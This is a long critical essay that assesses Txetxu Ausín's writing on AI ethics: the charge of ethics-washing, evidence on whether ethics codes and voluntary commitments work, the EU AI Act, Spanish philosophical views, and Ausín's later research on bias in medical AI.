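Ausín takes his most serious charge from Ochigame's 2019 article in The Intercept, *The Invention of “Ethical AI”*. Ochigame's main claim is that technology companies promoted "ethical AI" as part of a lobbying effort to avoid legal restrictions on controversial products. In the article, Ochigame describes working for 14 months in the Media Lab's AI ethics group under its director, Joichi Ito. Ochigame quit in August 2019, just after Ito apologised for his financial ties to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein.

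Some of the evidence is the technology industry's funding of AI ethics research. Facebook gave 7.5 million dollars for an AI ethics centre in Munich, and Amazon co-sponsored a 20-million-dollar research programme on fairness with the US National Science Foundation. The 27-million-dollar fund behind many of Ito's projects is a less clear case. Most of its money came from two technology investors, Reid Hoffman, who sat on Microsoft's board, and Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay. Omidyar also funds The Intercept, which published the criticism of this research, as the article discloses.

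Microsoft, Google and IBM all published principles or fairness tools in 2018, a year of scandals over Facebook's data and over contracts with the police, the Pentagon and immigration authorities. The timing also suggests an attempt to head off laws, but a company under attack might publish principles to calm its protesting staff or because it had accepted some of the criticism.

In a private message, Ito told David Siegel, a hedge-fund manager, that the Partnership would "water down" his group's warnings about algorithms that did not seem to work well, such as bail scores. In another, Ito recalled that Mustafa Suleyman, DeepMind's co-founder and the Partnership's founding co-chair, had wanted it to be much more than "white washing", but Ito thought it was "just taking the trajectory that these things take". Ausín probably found the word "whitewashing" here, and he uses it for what others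 call ethics-washing. Ito and Suleyman did not respond to requests for comment, and Microsoft declined to comment.

Ito's complaint is good evidence that one member thought the Partnership weakened its advice, because he was admitting something awkward about an alliance his own laboratory belonged to. It does not show that the companies founded the Partnership for that purpose, and his remark about Suleyman counts against the idea. Ochigame partly allows for this by arguing that the companies succeeded in shaping academic research whatever individuals intended. But an alibi implies intent, and the evidence better supports the weaker charge that research paid for by technology companies tends to favour adjusting their products over restricting them.

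The philosopher Thomas Metzinger had made a similar accusation eight months earlier. According to Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation* (2019), he said the companies were funding academic work to create an illusion of action and stall real regulation. Ochigame was therefore not alone in suspecting this, but Metzinger's accusation is not new evidence about the companies' motive.

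A survey of documents cannot establish motives, because it can only show who published a code and what is in it. Ausín writes that most documents on AI ethics rely on self-regulation and individual commitments instead of promoting better law. Jobin and colleagues, who surveyed 84 documents, did not count how many do this, but some of their figures give reason for caution about his claim. Governments and intergovernmental bodies issued 26 of the documents, and companies and their alliances issued 23. Only 24 were addressed to the issuer's own members or staff. One of the 84, a European Parliament report, asked for civil-law rules on robotics.

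Ausín also says that this talk of ethics was absent when AI began and then suddenly took hold. The money and the number of codes were new, but the Floridi article he cites in the same section refers to more than half a century of academic research on the subject, including 1960 papers by Norbert Wiener and Arthur Samuel.

He also simplifies Ochigame's argument about law. Ochigame distinguishes no regulation, moderate rules that require technical adjustments without much effect on profits, and rules that restrict or ban a technology. Companies tend to accept either of the first two. Microsoft, for example, lobbied in Washington state for a law requiring bias tests on face recognition while San Francisco and three other cities were banning their own agencies from using it. Some large firms may prefer mild rules to none, because they can afford compliance teams more easily than small rivals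 can. A company that asks for regulation may therefore still be using ethics to get the kind it wants.

Ausín's term "whitewashing" covers two practices that Floridi separates. "Ethics bluewashing" means making misleading claims or taking superficial measures to look more ethical, while "ethics lobbying" means using ethics to delay, weaken or avoid good legislation. A company can do either without the other. Floridi recommends transparency and public education against bluewashing, and good law, proper enforcement and exposure against lobbying. His remaining risk, "ethics shirking", is doing less ethical work wherever it seems to bring less return, as when a firm treats gig workers worse than its employees.

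Floridi was a member of the ethics advisory council that Google set up and then closed in April 2019 after protests about another member. He still defends self-regulation as a complement to law. It can guide people where no law exists yet, help them interpret vague laws, or set a higher standard than the law does. Ausín says little about this use of voluntary codes, and his criticism would be more convincing if he had explained how to distinguish it from using codes to avoid law.

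### Whether codes change what people do

Even a sincere code may have little effect. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine they had just joined a company as a lead developer. About half learned only that the company had strong ethical standards. The others learned that its culture was based on the association's code, and saw a short version of it. Everyone then chose what to do in 11 situations, most drawn from real dilemmas developers had posted online.

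The code of ethics made no statistically significant difference in any of the 11 situations. One situation resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers wrote software to cheat emissions tests. Of the 49 professionals who had seen the code of ethics, 21 were willing to write such software, as were 21 of the 56 who had not seen it.

This is weaker evidence against codes than it looks. The groups were so small that the study could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points, and the comparison group had also heard that the company cared about ethics. Reading a code for a few minutes is also very different from working under one that managers enforce. Nineteen students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal afterwards, and none of them had agreed to write the cheating software. McNamara and colleagues suggest that real cases may influence developers more than principles do. However,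 students who follow such news may already have been more cautious.

More recently, in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies of people working in the industry. They found meaningful progress, but also limited training, uneven support from employers and a lack of methods that suit everyday work. Three of the seven authors work at Microsoft Research, so the arrangement that worried Ochigame continues, though the findings are not very favorable to the industry.

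Developers have also begun to write ethical rules for machines to follow. In *Ethics by Configuration*, Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026) studied 40,079 files of instructions for AI coding agents, programs that write and change software with some independence. They compared the files with the Australian government's eight AI ethics principles and found matching instructions in 39.4% of the files. Instructions that matched accountability usually required the agent to get human approval, and those that matched fairness dealt with accessibility and translation. These instructions are much more specific than the principles they correspond to.

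However, the instructions mostly protect the software's developers and maintainers. They mention users less often, and society or the environment only rarely. Gao and colleagues also counted any instruction that matched a principle, even if its writer was only thinking of good engineering. Nobody has tested whether the agents follow the instructions. Ausín wants ethics to consider everyone a technology affects, but people who put principles into practice can evidently leave most of them out.

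Companies' voluntary promises have had mixed results. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) used public disclosures to score 16 companies on eight commitments they had made to the US government in 2023. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%. On protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. Companies may do more than they disclose, particularly about security, but a commitment is of little use to outsiders who cannot check it.

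The essay is little help with any of this. Its main proposal is "ethics by design", which means asking ethical questions from a technology's conception through its development. Ausín doesn't explain who should ask them, or who could stop a project if the answers were bad. Ausín and Robles Carrillo go slightly further by listing seven features that make a code effective: participation, flexibility, adherence, communication, monitoring, training and dissemination. They don't explain how to achieve these in a company that doesn't want them. The independent inspectors Ausín proposes as part of his demand for explanation would probably do more for ethics than anything he recommends here.

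### Applying the charges to the essay

The essay deplores lists of principles but includes its own list of nine duties. As the table shows, each duty has a counterpart in the principles that Jobin and colleagues found. In its favour, the list includes the environment and solidarity, which most of the 84 documents left out. But an organisation could still pick the duties that suit it from this list as easily as from any other.

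Ausín would answer that ethics is "basically a question", so the duties are things to ask about, not a checklist. But he also calls the six older duties minimum requirements, and a requirement needs somebody to enforce it, which leads back to law.

Ausín's appeal to trust is harder to defend against his own criticism of spurious ethics. Jobin and colleagues found that private-sector documents particularly emphasized building trust, while a smaller number of sources warned that trust may reduce scrutiny of the companies that make AI. A company that wanted ethics for the sake of its reputation could quote Ausín's conclusion. But he also says that AI should serve the common good and treat people justly, and these aims go beyond reputation.

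Criticism of ethics-washing can also go too far. In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020), the legal scholar Elettra Bietti warned that critics may treat all ethics as a corporate tool and reject moral reasoning itself, which people need to explain what is wrong with a product or a law. Ausín avoids this mistake because he attacks the misuse of ethics to defend its proper use. Ochigame comes closer to it, but grants that some of the research is useful and nuanced. The objection to bail scores, which came from inside Ito's ethics group, was itself a moral argument.

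### Ethics beside law

Ausín responds more fully to the charge that ethics is used as an alibi in his article with Robles Carrillo. They argue that ethics and law cannot replace each other even when they contain the same rule. Breaking an ethical rule may bring disapproval, but when the rule is also law, the offender faces a penalty and a court can order redress for the victim. If a company substitutes ethics for law, the public loses that protection. Ethics also suffers, because it stops being critical reflection and becomes a poor substitute for rules.

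Ausín thinks that law and ethics need each other. Law can make a voluntary value compulsory. Ethics helps lawmakers design new rules, as with self-driving cars, and reconsider old ones, as when new technology changes what data protection has to cover. It also gives laws legitimacy by connecting them to values that people share. Ausín overstates this last point by claiming that a law on biometric recognition would be bound to fail if it ignored public opposition, since governments often keep unpopular surveillance laws in force for years.

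Robles Carrillo and Ausín would reserve new laws for matters that nobody had foreseen, such as the legal status of AI systems or a right to psychological continuity. They point out that human rights already apply to digital technology, and that states can extend many existing rules to it by analogy. Other rules, such as those on civil liability, need revision.

Ausín writes much less about law. He mentions the need for new legal instruments but discusses none in particular, although the European Commission had proposed its AI Act in April 2021, less than eight weeks before the journal received the manuscript. The Act became law in 2024. Since February 2025 it has banned some uses of AI, including predicting solely from a person's profile that they will commit a crime, and companies that break the bans risk fines of up to 7% of their worldwide turnover. In 2019 a Commission expert group had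 published voluntary ethics guidelines, which Floridi, a member of the group, recommended as a public standard. These guidelines helped to shape the Act, and its preamble refers to them.

The Act also shows how codes and law can work together. Developers of general-purpose models may sign a code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the Act. Meta refused to sign, but the legal duties still apply to it. The rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027. Until those rules apply, companies in these areas have more room to rely on their own promises.

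Spain created an AI supervisory agency, AESIA, in 2023. In March 2025 its government approved a draft law to set penalties under the Act, including fines for failing to label AI-generated images, sound or video of real people. These measures are closer to the independent authority Ausín wanted than any code of principles is.

Some heads of AI laboratories now ask for binding rules. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the rules would serve the companies they were supposed to control. Ausín's charge that companies offer ethics in place of law does not fit a company that asks for law. Ochigame's charge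 does, since it allows for firms that seek rules they find acceptable, but it applies to only part of Amodei's plan. Government power to block a training run could cost Anthropic a great deal of money. Outside testing is more ambiguous, because the largest laboratories can afford it more easily than a rival trying to catch up.

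## How the essay has been cited, and Ausín's work since 2021

Few writers seem to have discussed the essay in print. Web searches for its Spanish title, its DOI, and its author and year found no text that cites it. Such searches miss many bibliographies, and a citation index such as Google Scholar may well list some citations, but the searches would probably have found a debate if the essay had started one.

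Surprisingly, a 2024 article on teaching ethics to engineers by Antonio Luis Terrones Rodríguez and Mariana Rocha Bernardi cites nothing by Ausín, although Terrones Rodríguez was a postdoctoral researcher in Ausín's applied ethics group when they wrote it. *El valor de la ética aplicada en los estudios de ingeniería* discusses biased algorithms, opaque systems, responsible research and innovation, and solutionism, all of which are in the essay. It cites ProPublica's *Machine Bias* and an article by Aníbal Monasterio Astobiza, one of Ausín's regular co-authors. The most likely reason for the omission is that the essay is a short synthesis, and a writer who needs the ProPublica findings can cite ProPublica directly. The lack of citations is therefore poor evidence about whether Ausín is right.

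Ausín's "ethics by design" requires someone to ask the ethical questions, and Terrones Rodríguez and Rocha Bernardi want engineers to do it. They point out that the European and Spanish plans for trustworthy AI contain no specific strategy for teaching applied ethics. They want courses to focus more on "macroethics", the effects of engineering on society, than on the choices an individual engineer faces. Engineers with that training would probably notice more problems, but they would still need permission to stop a project.

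### Other Spanish views

For their moral theory, Terrones Rodríguez and Rocha Bernardi turn to Adela Cortina, one of Spain's best-known moral philosophers. In an address to the Royal Academy of Moral and Political Sciences, Cortina (2026) quotes Kate Crawford's claim in *Atlas of AI* that large-scale AI takes so much capital to build that it ends up serving already dominant interests. Cortina suspects that science and technology are once again turning into an ideology, a charge the Frankfurt School philosophers made in the twentieth century. They thought that "instrumental reason", which finds efficient means, was prevailing over reasoning about which ends people could share. In her 2024 book, *¿Ética o ideología de la inteligencia artificial?*, Cortina calls the decline of such shared reasoning an eclipse of "communicative reason" and a radical challenge to democracy.

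Cortina and Ausín agree that AI is not neutral and that ethics has to ask what AI is for. But Ausín mainly accuses companies of using ethics as an alibi, whereas Cortina criticises a way of thinking. If she is right, a company could follow its code of ethics sincerely and still never ask what its AI is for. This makes her charge harder to prove than Ausín's, but it doesn't depend on anyone's hidden motives, where his evidence was weakest.

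Cortina's tradition, discourse ethics, also gives public deliberation a better purpose than the one in the essay, where Ausín recommends participation partly because it makes research more acceptable and trusted. In discourse ethics, which Jürgen Habermas and Karl-Otto Apel developed, a rule is legitimate only if everyone it affects could accept it after free and equal discussion. If parents and teachers discuss a program for marking exams and reject it, the discussion has still succeeded. But the millions of people affected by a credit-scoring program cannot all take part, so somebody has to choose who speaks for them, and people can dispute that choice too.

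Fernando Llano Alonso of the University of Seville, in *Ética(s) de la Inteligencia Artificial y Derecho* (2024), comes closest to Ausín's division between old and new duties, though he does not mention Ausín when he discusses principles. He follows Floridi in adding a fifth principle, "explicability", to the four principles of medical ethics. Explicability covers both how a system works and who is responsible for the way it works. Floridi and colleagues proposed this scheme in 2018, three years before Ausín's essay. Their scheme combines two of the demands that Ausín calls new, explanation and responsibility, and treats most of his old duties as inherited from medicine.

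The scheme also includes an argument, absent from the essay, that explicability supports the other four principles. Nobody can tell whether a system does good or harm without understanding what it does. People need to know how a system would act in their place before they can sensibly choose to delegate a decision to it. When something goes badly wrong, they have to know why before they can hold the right person responsible.

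Ausín counts bias as new, but Llano Alonso discusses discrimination under justice, one of the four inherited principles. Llano Alonso's placement fits the problem's long history better.

Llano Alonso takes up a question that Ausín leaves open, which is who should be held responsible when no person fully controls what a machine does and blaming the machine is not enough. Llano Alonso sees two solutions. People can regain meaningful control over the machine, or the law and morality can hold them responsible for some things they do not control. The law already does the latter under strict liability, which makes a manufacturer pay for the damage a defective product causes even if nobody was careless. Either solution leaves a person or a company to pay the victim, unlike Ausín's idea of responsible artefacts.

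Llano Alonso misreports the Montreal Declaration, a set of AI principles from 2018. He writes that, under the declaration, it is unreasonable to blame developers and users when the AI system is shown to be "responsable" for the harm, but the declaration's word is "reliable". The actual exception covers harm caused by a reliable system used as intended, which is much narrower than the one he describes.

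Llano Alonso, writing after the release of ChatGPT, gives far more space than Ausín does to the fear of losing control of AI. He begins with the open letter of March 2023 that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, then turns to alignment, the problem of making a system's goals match human values. He asks how people could agree on a moral code for machines when they have never agreed on one for themselves. He is still hopeful, and expects experts, researchers and AI companies to converge gradually on minimum universal standards. He also welcomes the EU's AI Act. Ausín has less faith in the companies, and their mixed record on voluntary promises partly justifies his doubt.

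Sara Degli-Esposti, who works at the same institute as Ausín, does not cite him either. Her *Automatización y autonomía moral* (2026) describes AI as a sociotechnical system and rejects catalogues of ethical principles treated as "magic formulas". Like Ausín, she criticises solutionism and wants ethics to be present from the design stage. She credits the first point to Evgeny Morozov and the second to Floridi, so shared reading is enough to explain the overlap.

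Degli-Esposti's main argument comes from the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset, who wrote in 1914 that he was himself and his circumstances, and could not save himself without saving them. She argues that AI is now part of everyone's circumstances, and that each generation is responsible for what it makes of them. She thinks people today do not know what they ought to want from AI, and compares them to King Midas, who got his wish and regretted it. Instead of another list of principles, she would like developers, investors and users to explain their own convictions and decisions and let others judge them.

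Degli-Esposti holds users responsible along with developers, because using AI helps to improve it. This responsibility is much more plausible for developers, since a person who asks a chatbot for a recipe may add a little to its training data, while the developer chooses the data, the safeguards and the release date. Her proposal also has the same gap as Ausín's "ethics by design", because investors can publish their convictions, and the public can condemn them, without changing what the company builds.

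She does extend the discussion of bias to generative AI, which produces new text, images or sound. Her example is *The Next Rembrandt*, a 2016 project whose makers scanned the painter's 346 known paintings. Their software found that a typical Rembrandt was a portrait of a white man between 30 and 40 with facial hair, dark clothes, a white collar and a hat. The new picture shows such a man, although Rembrandt also painted women. This is hardly unfair in a single portrait, which has to show somebody, but an image generator that gave the most typical answer to every request for a doctor or a manager would show almost only white men. The program that labelled photographs of cooks exaggerated the majority in much the same way.

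### Accuracy against explanation

Ausín's work after the essay was largely about medicine and care. His curriculum vitae lists six articles from 2022, three on AI and three on care and vulnerability. The most useful for the essay's argument is *"Just" accuracy?*, which Jon Rueda, Ausín and four colleagues published in *AI & Society*. It is a philosophical argument about whether hospitals may distribute scarce treatment using a program that nobody can explain.

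Rueda and colleagues were replying to the philosopher Alex John London, who argued in 2019 that accuracy matters more than explanation in medical AI. Doctors have long prescribed drugs that work for reasons nobody fully understands, and London saw no reason to hold software to a higher standard if trials show that it works. Rueda and colleagues accept that accuracy is very important for justice, because better predictions get more benefit from limited resources. But they argue that the procedure has to be fair as well as the outcome, and that a program nobody can explain threatens accountability, transparency and the avoidance of bias. Their main example is liver transplants.

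The example shows why London's comparison with drugs is incomplete. A patient who takes a poorly understood drug at least gets treated. A patient ranked low by a program may die because someone else got the liver, and so has a stronger claim to be told why.

American hospitals have ranked liver patients since 2002 with a score called MELD, which shows the value of a formula people can read. It uses a few blood tests, including one for creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail. Women usually have less muscle and so produce less creatinine, which made them look healthier than they were. Doctors could trace the problem to a particular term in the formula, and a revised version gives women extra points. But the United States adopted that revision only in 2023, so the open formula made the unfairness easier to find without preventing two decades of it.

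The choice is hardest when the opaque program is more accurate. Suppose that 80 of every 100 liver recipients survive for five years when a hospital uses a simple score, and 85 when it uses a program nobody can explain. If the hospital insisted on explanation, five fewer recipients in every hundred would survive that long. Rueda and colleagues end with recommendations for hospitals that are considering such programs, so they evidently do not treat explanation as an absolute requirement. In this paper, Ausín and his co-authors work through the kind of conflict between duties that the essay passes over.

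### Bias in pandemic software

From November 2020 to October 2022, Ausín also took part in a project on bias in COVID-19 algorithms, which the BBVA Foundation funded with 72,098 euros. The project was already under way when he wrote the essay. It produced a literature review, *Bias in algorithms of AI systems developed for COVID-19* (2022), by Janet Delgado, Alicia de Manuel and colleagues, including Ausín. They looked for studies that mentioned bias in software for contact tracing, or for predicting which patients were most at risk and deciding whom to treat first. Their search covered March 2020 to April 2021 and found 1,054 articles, and they included 20 in the review.

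Delgado and colleagues found that the main biases came from how people collected and managed data. This supports the essay's claim that prejudice often enters AI through the data. They also warned that developers who build an international tool from one region's data may make bias worse, since the course of an epidemic depends on local conditions. Clinical studies seemed to underestimate the social determinants of health, such as income, housing and work. A tool trained on hospital records, for example, has no data on people who were too poor or too far away to reach a hospital.

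None of the 20 articles specifically addressed gender bias, although both studies that Ausín uses in the essay to illustrate bias in data are about gender. This gap in the research does not show that the software treated men and women equally. A review of this type maps what researchers have written about, so it cannot measure how biased the programs were or how many patients they harmed. Its evidence is also limited to 20 articles from the first year of the pandemic.

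In 2023, De Manuel, Ausín and their co-authors published a follow-up in *Big Data and Society* on assessing and reducing bias in medical AI. They reviewed the tools available for preventing bias and concluded that laws and strategies had paid too little attention to social determinants of health. They recommended that people from a wider range of professions help develop medical AI, which is more specific than anything the essay says about who should take part.

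### Care, intimacy and mourning

Several smaller projects continue parts of the essay. In 2022, Ausín and his colleagues wrote about governing AI in the Global South through human rights, taking up his complaint that rich countries dominate the debate. They also kept arguing for neurorights. Ausín Díez lists a project, running from 2021 to 2023, on the law of "digital medicines", which contain a sensor and transmit data about the patient. A doctor can use the data to see that a forgetful patient has missed a dose, but an insurer could see it too, so the duties to maximise benefit and protect privacy again conflict.

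In two talks in 2022, Ausín returned to questions the essay had left unsettled. One, at a conference on AI and democracy, was on the "scope and limits" of ethics for AI. The other, at the World Congress of Bioethics, was called *In AI-for-Healthcare We Trust?* The question mark is promising because the essay so readily treats trust as a goal, but a title isn't evidence that he had changed his mind.

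Ausín does not appear to have revised the essay for generative AI. Its demand for explanation assumes a system that helps decide something about a person, such as whether to grant a loan. A chatbot that invents a book or a court case can mislead the person who relies on it without deciding anything about anyone. The essay includes no duty of truthfulness that would cover this, so a new version would need to add one as well as new examples.

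Ausín's opening lecture at the eighth Congress of Bioethics and Research Ethics, *La transformación de los afectos por la inteligencia artificial* (2025), discussed how AI is changing people's affections, focusing on intimacy and mourning. These subjects are more urgent now that chatbots are fluent enough to act as companions or imitate the dead. The essay touches on them in its discussion of personal identity, where Ausín worries that AI may change how people see their relationships with others. It returns to them in the conclusion, where he calls for "tecnologías entrañables", or endearing technologies, an idea he takes from Miguel Ángel Quintanilla and colleagues. Such technologies should be open, understandable and under people's control. Ausín adds that they should strengthen social ties without isolating anyone from life offline.

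A companion chatbot is a difficult test of that ideal, because it can be kind and always available while its user sees less and less of other people. A program that imitates a dead husband from his old messages raises a further problem, because Ausín wants people to be active collaborators in any reuse of their data, and the husband can no longer agree or refuse. The program may comfort his widow or make it harder for her to accept his death. An analysis based on the ethics of care would start with her needs, but it would also have to cover what the company gains from keeping her talking.
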